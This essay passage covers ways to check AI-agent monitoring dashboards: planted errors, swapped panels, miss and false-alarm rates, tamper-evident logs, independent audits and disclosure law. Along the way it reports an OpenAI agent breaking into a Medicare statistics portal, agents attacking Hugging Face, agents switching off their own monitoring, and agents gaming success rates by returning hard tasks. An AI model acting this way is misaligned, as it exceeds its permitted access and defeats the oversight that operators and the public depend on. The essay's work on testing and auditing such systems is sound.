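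Wu found two failures of this kind when moving the checker out of trial mode, in which its findings had no effect. The program never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so it would have stayed in trial mode regardless of the setting. After Wu fixed this, the reports indicated that the findings affected the system's quality scores, but the scores were identical to those in trial mode because the software added the findings after it had already prepared the scoring.

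The unaltered run is important because many faults look normal without a comparison. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in five agent applications and kept a clean run of the same input for each. They gave language models the record of one faulty run and asked which fault it contained. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time. Adding the clean run helped with some faults, but not with a bypassed policy check, where the record shows a pass. The wholesaler is better placed than these models were because it knows its own policy and can tell that a pass is wrong.

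Ordinary variation in the readings can also hide a planted fault. When Zhang and colleagues delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the agents' other work took varying amounts of time. The wholesaler should run the unaltered invoice several times to learn how much the readings vary when no fault is planted.

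Software can plant faults that are hard to create by hand. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that adds delays and rate-limit errors (refusals caused by too many requests). The second program also marks the affected log entry as faulty. A display that reads the same log could flag the fault just by reading the mark, so testers should remove such marks, as Zhang and colleagues did.

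The test result also depends on which errors the wholesaler plants. Wu's checker caught all six known errors in its test set, and when Wu disabled the relevant rule for each error, the checker missed it, which confirmed that the rules were responsible. But the rules caught none of four errors of kinds they were not designed for. If the wholesaler plants only the kinds of errors listed in the vendor's brochure, the light will probably do very well. A better source is the wholesaler's own past expensive mistakes, such as one involving a supplier whose bank details changed halfway through a month.

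Airport security has used planted errors for years. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. The results are useful only if people collect them, and GAO found in 2016 that some airports had not reported theirs as TSA policy required. Planted errors also have to stay out of the real records. Automated tests of Wu's checker added invented failures to its history about three times a day for roughly two months.

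### Swap in readings from another run

A reading can track changes in the system's state and still be useless to the people reading it. One way to check whether it helps them is a sham test, in which some readers unknowingly see a panel from a different run. If they don't notice, and their decisions are as good as those of readers who see the real panel, the real panel isn't helping.

The best-known test of this type comes from research on image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to call it, say, a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. Maps made with plain gradients and GradCAM did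 change, but those made with Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even after the whole network was random.

The maps that didn't change looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird will naturally think the network relied on the bird. With another method, integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, although the map's record of which pixels counted for or against the answer was scrambled almost immediately. They conclude that looking at the maps is a poor way to judge them.

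They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which left no real connection between picture and label to learn. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible.

A failed check doesn't always mean a method is bad. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task and the images. Guided Backprop passed a modified version of the test when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Before rejecting a display, an operator should run a sham comparison on their own kind of work rather than rely on someone else's result.

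Although the wholesaler can't randomise the vendor's model, it can randomise which panel goes with which invoice. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this with written explanations of weekly electricity forecasts in *Quality Without Usefulness*. Readers correctly judged how far off a forecast was 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. These differences could easily be chance. Both kinds of explanation slightly raised the readers' confidence. The readers were language models, so the experiment is a better guide to the method than to how people behave.

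Random swaps wouldn't work well for the wholesaler, because if about 93% of its lights are green, most swaps would replace one green light with another. It should pick 20 red runs and 20 green ones, check the right answer for each, and shuffle the panels among half of them. It also has to hide supplier names and amounts on the panels, since these would reveal the swap. Clerks then decide whether to approve each entry, and afterwards say whether the panel seemed to belong to it.

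If the clerks do as well with the wrong panels as with the right ones, they may be ignoring the panel, or the panel may show nothing specific to the run. The wholesaler can find out which by giving a clerk five panels and five runs to match. Guessing gets one match right on average. If the clerk can't do better than that, the panels are practically interchangeable.

The wholesaler should test the panel by counting how many correct decisions the clerks make with it, rather than by asking how much they like it. In a puzzle experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, but scored higher with the useful ones.

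### Count misses and false alarms

The wholesaler now needs to know how often the light is wrong on its own invoices. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs each month are bad, meaning that the agent records the wrong amount or the wrong supplier. The light flags 80% of the bad runs and 5% of the 9,800 good ones. Then suppliers start sending longer invoices, and the light flags only 40% of the bad runs.

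| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs the light catches | 160 | 80 |
| Bad runs it misses | 40 | 120 |
| Good runs it flags | 490 | 490 |
| Red lights in total | 650 | 570 |
| Share of red lights that are right | 25% | 14% |
| Share of green lights that are wrong | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The number of red lights falls by 12% while the number of misses triples. A manager who looks only at the panel may credit the vendor with an improvement. The total would be the same if the light were as accurate as before and the agent had improved, with about 93 bad runs instead of 200, so someone has to check invoices to find out which happened.

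Similarly, the simplest Gemini probe missed nearly every attack in very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that its false alarms on ordinary requests also fell, from 1.05% to 0.5%.

An operator needs to know a display's false alarm rate as well as its catch rate, because a warning light that is always red catches every failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports both rates for two methods of detecting failed runs. One caught 60% of the failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs, and the other caught 54% with a false alarm rate of 17%. The first is clearly better, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as nearly 5%, which for the wholesaler would mean 490 unnecessary checks a month. A later batch of 64 good runs also had no false alarms, which lowers the upper limit to a little over 2%.

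An operator can learn even less from a period with no red lights. Wu's checker raised no alarms in its first 12 days of full operation, so its precision (correct alarms divided by all alarms) was undefined. Wu had written down in advance that a quiet period would not count as success, and reported it that way. The wholesaler should do the same, and decide what counts as a bad run before anyone sees the colour of the light.

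### How many cases to check

Checking only the red runs won't reveal the problem, because the display shows every bad run it misses as green. Checking 100 random green runs won't help much either. They would include 0.4 bad runs on average before the change and 1.3 after it, so the staff could easily find none in either month.

The number that matters is how many known bad runs the wholesaler has for each period. Medical researchers face the same question when they compare diagnostic tests, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, a dental study, uses a standard formula for it:

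n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a fall from 80% to 40%, p is 0.6. The two terms in the brackets are about 1.36 and 0.53. The square of their sum is about 3.57, and dividing that by 0.16 gives 22.3, so the wholesaler needs 23 bad runs from before the change and 23 from after it.

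Only 2% of runs are bad, so staff would have to check about 1,150 random invoices in each period to find 23 bad ones. At three minutes each, that is about 58 hours of work per period. Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 80% to 70%, takes 294 bad runs in each period, or 14,700 checked invoices, which is more than the wholesaler handles in a month.

Measuring the catch rate precisely is also expensive. *What is the significance of a new breast mass*, a study of cancer diagnosis, shows the usual calculation:

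n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the margin of error. For a catch rate of 80%, give or take 5 points, the wholesaler would need 246 bad runs, and so 12,300 checked invoices. A planning table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* asks for slightly more, 264 cases, for an interval of the same width, and 715 for one 6 points wide.

The wholesaler can save money by using planted errors. Running 23 of them a month would probably reveal a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 40%, and would take a clerk a few hours instead of a week and a half. But if real mistakes are subtler than the planted ones, the light will catch a smaller share of them, so the wholesaler should still check a large random sample, perhaps once a year and after any major update.

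If too few bad runs turn up, the operator should make no claim about how well the display detects them. Dubey planned to test how well a monitor detected invented facts and set a minimum of ten cases, but only two occurred in the 55 planned runs. The paper reports this and gives no detection rate for invented facts.

### Compare with an independent record

So far the wholesaler has relied on the vendor's account of which runs took place. It can check that account against its own ledger, its bank statements and its suppliers' statements. If the panel lists 10,000 completed runs and the ledger has 9,940 new entries, 60 invoices are missing from the ledger even though the panel showed their runs as completed.

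Missing work deserves particular attention because a display based on the quality of output can't measure output that doesn't exist. Wu reviewed 24 past failures of the agent system and found that 16 left no sign in its output, including processes that died silently and updates that nobody had installed. A count from an independent source can reveal these failures, though it doesn't measure quality.

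The wholesaler can also keep its own log of the agent's tool calls if it runs the connection between the agent and the accounts system. *AgentCheck* does this, recording each call before the result reaches the agent. If the agent reports that it looked up a purchase order and the log contains no such request, the report is wrong.

When two records disagree, someone has to find out which is right. Wu's checker recognised three codes for a failed job, but the jobs had since started using others. If every job had failed in one of the new ways on the same day, the checker would have recorded no serious problems while a separate watchdog raised the alarm. Records can also fail together. Both of Wu's monitors ran on one computer, so neither recorded anything when it was off. The wholesaler's log should therefore be on a machine that the agent's software doesn't depend on.

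Independent records have biases too. An underpaid supplier will soon complain, but an overpaid one may not, so complaints will undercount the agent's overpayments. Supplier statements are a fairer check because they list every invoice.

### Test the readers on runs where the system is wrong

An accurate light can still lead to bad decisions if clerks misread it or stop thinking when it is green. The only way to find out whether this happens is to watch clerks handle runs where the agent made a mistake.

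The study by Palod and colleagues on false trust is a good model for such a test. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants couldn't do well by accepting everything. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Everyone saw the same four problems, which made the groups comparable. Each participant also saw four more chosen at random, so that the results didn't depend on a handful of questions.

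The researchers also asked people whether they could solve each problem themselves. Participants who saw no explanation judged 80% of the answers correctly when they said they knew the solution, but only 46.7% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. Almost any panel would therefore look harmless in a test that used only simple invoices, because the clerks could check those without it.

A test should also include unusual cases. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the data behind some electricity forecasts and asked their language-model readers which forecasts were unreliable. The readers spotted 30% of the bad forecasts without explanations but only 15% with them, because the explanations described the false data as though it made sense. On ordinary forecasts the explanations seemed to help slightly, so a test without the falsified data would have made them look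 useful.

A reasonable test for the wholesaler has 40 runs, 20 of them bad. The light should be green for about half of the bad runs, because those are where it could do the most harm. Each clerk judges 20 runs with the panel and 20 without, with ten bad runs in each set, and some clerks get the sets the other way round. The panel fails if clerks accept more of the bad runs when they can see it, even if they also accept more of the good ones.

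A small office can detect only large effects. By the same formula as before, four clerks would be enough to show that the panel cut the share of bad runs they accept from 50% to 20%, but it would take 39 clerks to show a cut from 50% to 40%. These numbers are too low, because the formula treats ten judgements by one clerk as if they came from ten different people.

Clerks will also look harder in a test where half the runs are bad than at work, where one in 50 is. Once the clerks have practiced, the wholesaler can add a few bad runs to their normal queue, as airports add fake threats to X-ray images, and stop those entries before any money leaves the account.

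### What a customer can't test

Suppose the vendor adds a new reading, "model's doubt about this supplier: 72%", and says it comes from the model's activations. The wholesaler can test whether high readings predict mistakes, which may be all it needs. But it has no way to test whether the reading comes from the activations, because an ordinary program that reads the invoice could produce the same number. Chen and colleagues could change their chatbot's activations and see whether its answers changed, but customers of a closed model can't change its activations.

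Even with access to the activations, an operator can't always tell whether a display is honest. Sparse autoencoders are widely used to split activations into features that people can name. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose important parts were fixed at random values or kept close to random. On a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. In a second test, on artificial data whose true features were known, three of four designs found only 7 to 9% of those features while still reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. A vendor could therefore publish excellent scores of this kind for a reading that has little to do with how its model works.

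Customers also can't see most of the changes a vendor makes. If the vendor raises the score at which the light turns red, the wholesaler will get fewer alerts and no explanation. Planting errors every month would probably reveal a large change, but by then a month's bad invoices may have gone through, and the results wouldn't show whether the vendor had changed the light, the model or its hidden instructions. The test account may not run the same version as the live one, so some errors should be planted in the live system.

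A vendor could recognise test invoices that repeat every month and handle them differently, so the wholesaler should vary the names and amounts. It should also save each day's readings somewhere the vendor can't edit them, and compare them with the panel's history later. If a light that was red in the saved readings is green in the panel's history, the wholesaler should ask the vendor to explain the change. A customer can't verify the explanation without seeing the vendor's code and records, so an outside auditor should check it.

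## What rules, audits and records would make a public display trustworthy?

Suppose the vendor of the wholesaler's invoice agent states on its website that 99.6% of green-lit invoices were correct last month. The wholesaler can check this against its own ledger, but prospective buyers and the suppliers whose payments depend on the agent have no such ledger. They need a reason to believe the figure that doesn't depend on trusting the vendor.

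The figure could mislead them in at least five ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

| What the vendor could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Change what counts as "correct" | Published definitions with version numbers and dates |
| Delete or edit the records of bad runs | Complete records that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Grade its own work generously | A measurer the vendor doesn't control |
| Stop publishing when the figure falls | A duty to publish bad readings |
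| Make the figure up | A penalty for false readings |

All five exist somewhere, though mostly outside AI. No AI vendor's public display is known to have the full set.

### Definitions with dates

When longer invoices halved the light's catch rate, the number of bad runs among the wholesaler's green ones rose from 40 in 9,350 to 120 in 9,430, so the published figure should have dropped from 99.6% to 98.7%. But suppose that in 80 of those 120 runs the agent recorded the right amount and the wrong supplier. If the vendor now counts an invoice as correct whenever the amount is right, only 40 errors remain and the website still shows 99.6%. Every number is accurate, but readers can't tell that the definition of a correct invoice has changed.

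A versioned definition prevents this. The vendor would publish what counts as correct, which runs it leaves out, which model it tested and the score at which the light turns red. It would keep the old versions online and, after a change, report both the old and new figures for a while. Government statisticians already do this. Before the United States changed its unemployment survey in 1994, it ran the new version alongside the old one for 18 months so people could tell a change in the survey from a change in the economy.

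The main drawback is that the vendor has to measure everything twice during the overlap, which discourages it from replacing a poor measure with a better one. Publishing an exact definition also makes a measure easier to game.

AI companies don't yet have common definitions to adopt. In September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on those, two companies could publish the same score while measuring different things.

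### Records that nobody can alter unnoticed

A monthly figure summarises thousands of log entries, and a vendor that controls the log can edit them. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint also depends on every earlier entry.

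In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each day's fingerprint is the remainder when 10 times the previous fingerprint, plus that day's number of bad runs, is divided by 97. The starting fingerprint is 1. On Monday there are 2 bad runs, which gives 10 × 1 + 2 = 12. On Tuesday there are 7, which gives 10 × 12 + 7 = 127, or 30 after subtracting 97. Later, somebody at the vendor changes Tuesday's 7 to a 1.

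| Day | Bad runs | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 30 | 24 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 10 | 47 |

Anyone who wrote down Wednesday's fingerprint, 10, will see that it no longer matches, even if they never saw Tuesday's entry. The vendor can recalculate the whole chain after an edit, so the method works only if an outsider, such as a customer, an auditor or a newspaper, holds a recent fingerprint.

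The vendor could easily cheat the toy rule by also changing Wednesday's entry to 61, which would make the chain end in 10 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody is known to have found two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The chain needs very little storage. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly runs would add about 320 kilobytes. Privacy is more of a problem, because nobody can edit the log even when a customer has a legal right to have their data erased. Engineers can handle this by keeping the personal details in a separate file and putting only a fingerprint of them in the chain.

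Public logs of a related design already protect web browsing. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new website certificates, the files used to confirm a site's identity, to appear in such logs, so a site's owner can spot a certificate that an impostor obtained for the site. In AI products, GitLab's downloadable session records are a step toward such logs, but they are for a single company and its auditor.

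A hash chain shows only that a record has not changed since somebody saved a fingerprint of it. If the agent's software wrongly recorded no bad runs on Tuesday, the chain would preserve the error. Deleting an old entry breaks the chain, but a run that the software never logged leaves no gap. An agent could therefore switch off its monitoring before acting, as OpenAI's agents showed is possible, and leave the chain intact. To catch missing runs, somebody has to compare the log with a count from another source, such as the wholesaler's ledger.

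### A measurer the vendor doesn't control

An outside auditor can check whether the entries are true, but the reliability of that check depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

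Most AI auditing still resembles the old system in Gujarat. The accord's six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists this deadline and the others. Each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same day, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline says when the auditors must finish or publish anything. The pledge about boards is weaker still. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they "will aim to" have an independent committee review compliance by the end of January. Under the accord, the auditors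 report to that committee, and no common auditor is created.

METR's review of Anthropic, the most thorough outside review so far, shows both what independence can achieve and its limits. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses AI models. It takes donations but no payment from the companies it reviews, though they have given it access and free use of their models, according to an Associated Press report in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw results for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and it interviewed staff.

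METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because making an employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

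METR has also published unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could compare the public report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had found that the matching section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and loosely framed questions. Someone with only the published reports could have criticised the survey, but not discovered the understatement.

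However, readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

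That disclosure is valuable because it helps readers decide how much weight to give the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states instead that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A standard sentence such as "some details omitted for confidentiality" would have fitted both reports, so it would not have helped readers tell these cases apart.

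Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to replicate it, making the risk worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding it from everyone else.

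A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and called the loss of verifiability a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic could also give a second team of experts the same access as METR and let them publish only whether they agree. This would be useful because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

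Readers of any such review also need to know whether a bad result would have been published. A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. If ten lowest-tier reviews appeared and all were favourable, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had blocked others. Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

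Deep access takes substantial resources from both the auditor and the company. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data and model architecture. Few organisations have staff who could do this work, and a vendor of invoice software would struggle to host six of them. Random checks by an auditor whom customers jointly choose and pay would be more realistic for such a product.

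### A duty to publish bad readings

An incident in Australia shows how long bad news can take to come out when no rule sets a deadline for disclosing it. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

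| What happened | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare | to 10 September | at least 29 |
| The government told the public | to 24 September | 14 |

Public anger was mainly about OpenAI's silence after it knew. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have made the news public about 26 days sooner, though the public would still have waited about ten weeks.

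Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the breach. The company already had the records, and it found the breach by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began this review only after its agents had made headlines in July by attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Even a complete log is of little use until somebody searches it, and if a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company gains time by discovering problems late. Rules that require companies to report problems therefore need to require them to search their logs as well.

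A reporting rule has to name somebody who will read the report. In this case, the Australian government was also slow to handle it. OpenAI emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) lists the failure of government systems to detect the intrusion among the matters under investigation.

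The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics and no individual medical records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. This matters when designing a reporting rule, because many reporting duties cover only serious harm and would not have applied here. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to report breaches within 72 hours, but only if they involve personal data. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a term that mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. Byrne's committee identified Britain's lack of any mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses as one of ten weaknesses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

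Some early reports will be wrong, and a detailed one could help other attackers before the vulnerability is fixed. The EU's data protection rule addresses the risk of error by letting an organisation send what it knows and add the rest later. To avoid helping attackers, a company can tell the victim at once and the public after the fix.

On a public dashboard, "incidents: 0" means very little by itself. OpenAI could have shown that figure for the Medicare portal in July and believed it. A better display would give the date of each incident, the date the company found it, and the share of runs it had searched. "No incidents found in the 5% of runs reviewed" is less impressive than "incidents: 0" but much harder to misread. The vendor should also publish on a fixed schedule, so that readers notice a missing month as easily as a bad one.

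### A penalty for false readings

Companies often ignore a duty to publish when there is no penalty for ignoring it. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all, and the regulator had not yet fined anyone.

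A penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose a false accuracy figure would bring a vendor $2 million in sales and has a one in ten chance of being detected. A fine of $1 million costs the vendor $100,000 on average, so lying is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $20 million, or the chance of detection would have to rise. Logs and audits raise that chance, which makes modest fines more effective.

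In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. In 2025 the FTC applied this standard to claims about a tool whose output is much like a dashboard reading. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, and the FTC alleged that its accuracy on general text was 53%, barely better than chance. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, keep evidence for future ones and notify customers, but it paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, only for breaking a later order, so the law is a weak deterrent for a vendor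 that expects to be caught once at most.

The FTC's power to demand documents may matter more. The agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. They let officials compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew at the time, which no customer can do, though they are not findings of wrongdoing.

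Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest companies. Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none is law.

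If the law punishes false figures but doesn't require vendors to publish any, a cautious lawyer will advise a vendor to publish nothing, or something too vague to be false, such as "industry-leading accuracy" instead of "99.6%". A penalty for false readings therefore works best together with a duty to publish specific ones.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on these matters, for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are directly relevant to dashboards.

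Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require vendors and operators to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against editing, and it doesn't give the public access to the logs.

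Under Article 13, vendors must give operators enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly. A vendor selling a status light to a bank would probably have to explain what makes it turn red. The instructions must also cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the vendor measured it, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must explain how to collect and read the logs too.

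Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The vendor must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This is sensible, though the hiring experiment suggests that awareness alone has a limited effect. Operators must assign oversight to competent people, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this year's revision of the law kept that duty.

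None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a vendor has some reason to launch early and then leave the design alone.

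Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A bank's customers in Europe should therefore know that they are talking to a chatbot, but they have no general right to know how often it is wrong. A model that the bank uses to decide who gets a loan will count as high-risk from December 2027. The wholesaler's invoice agent probably never will, because paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

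Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and giving regulators misleading information in response to a request can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That is a minor expense for a large bank, but it could be more than a small vendor earns from its first few customers.

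The Act provides for logs, definitions and penalties, but these mainly benefit operators and regulators, so a member of the public would still depend on an operator or regulator to act.

### Can audits become a ritual?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work. The organisation learns to produce the paperwork auditors like, and everyone feels reassured although the work hasn't changed. Audits under the accord could easily have the same problem. Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring function as intended, and a board committee is to review compliance with the accord. An auditor could satisfy both requirements by confirming that the company has a monitoring policy, a team and a log. OpenAI might have passed such a check in July, even with the Medicare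 breach in its records.

An audit is less likely to become a formality if the auditor tries to make the system fail. The wholesaler does this by planting a bad invoice and checking that the light turns red. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that METR took a similar approach at OpenAI and found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents. The auditor should choose the planted faults, keep them secret until the test is over, and publish how many the monitoring missed. An audit that has never found anything should be treated with suspicion, as should a light that has never turned red.

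### Do public figures invite gaming?

The best evidence for this objection comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons that performed bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared.

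The report cards led patients to hospitals that suited them better, but they also led doctors and hospitals to avoid operating on the sickest patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, because treatment became more expensive and patients' health got worse, especially among the very ill.

A surgeon's published death rate can fall even as more patients die. Suppose she operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones, who each have a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 die. If she turns the very ill away, 1.8 of 90 die and her published rate falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if the very ill have a 35% risk without surgery, 3.5 of them die instead of 2, and total deaths rise from 3.8 to 5.3. The real report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that the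 formula leaves out.

An AI vendor can raise its agent's success rate by having the agent hand back difficult invoices as "needs review", which leaves more of the work to staff. To guard against this, the vendor should publish how many tasks the agent refused or returned, and an outside measurer should sample from everything customers asked for, not just the tasks the agent finished. The measurer could also keep part of its test secret and change it from month to month. This conflicts to some extent with publishing exact definitions. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the figure means and how the measurer selects cases, but withhold the cases until after the test.

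The surgeons' case is a strong argument against a single league table but a weaker one against disclosure in general, because the damage came from a figure that providers could improve by choosing their patients. A count of incidents, or a statement of what an auditor wasn't allowed to publish, is harder to improve by turning customers away.

### Who can act on the information?

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that laws requiring companies to disclose information seldom lead people to make better decisions. People face too many disclosures, don't read most of them and often can't interpret the ones they do read. Lawmakers still like the method because it seems to solve a problem at little public expense.

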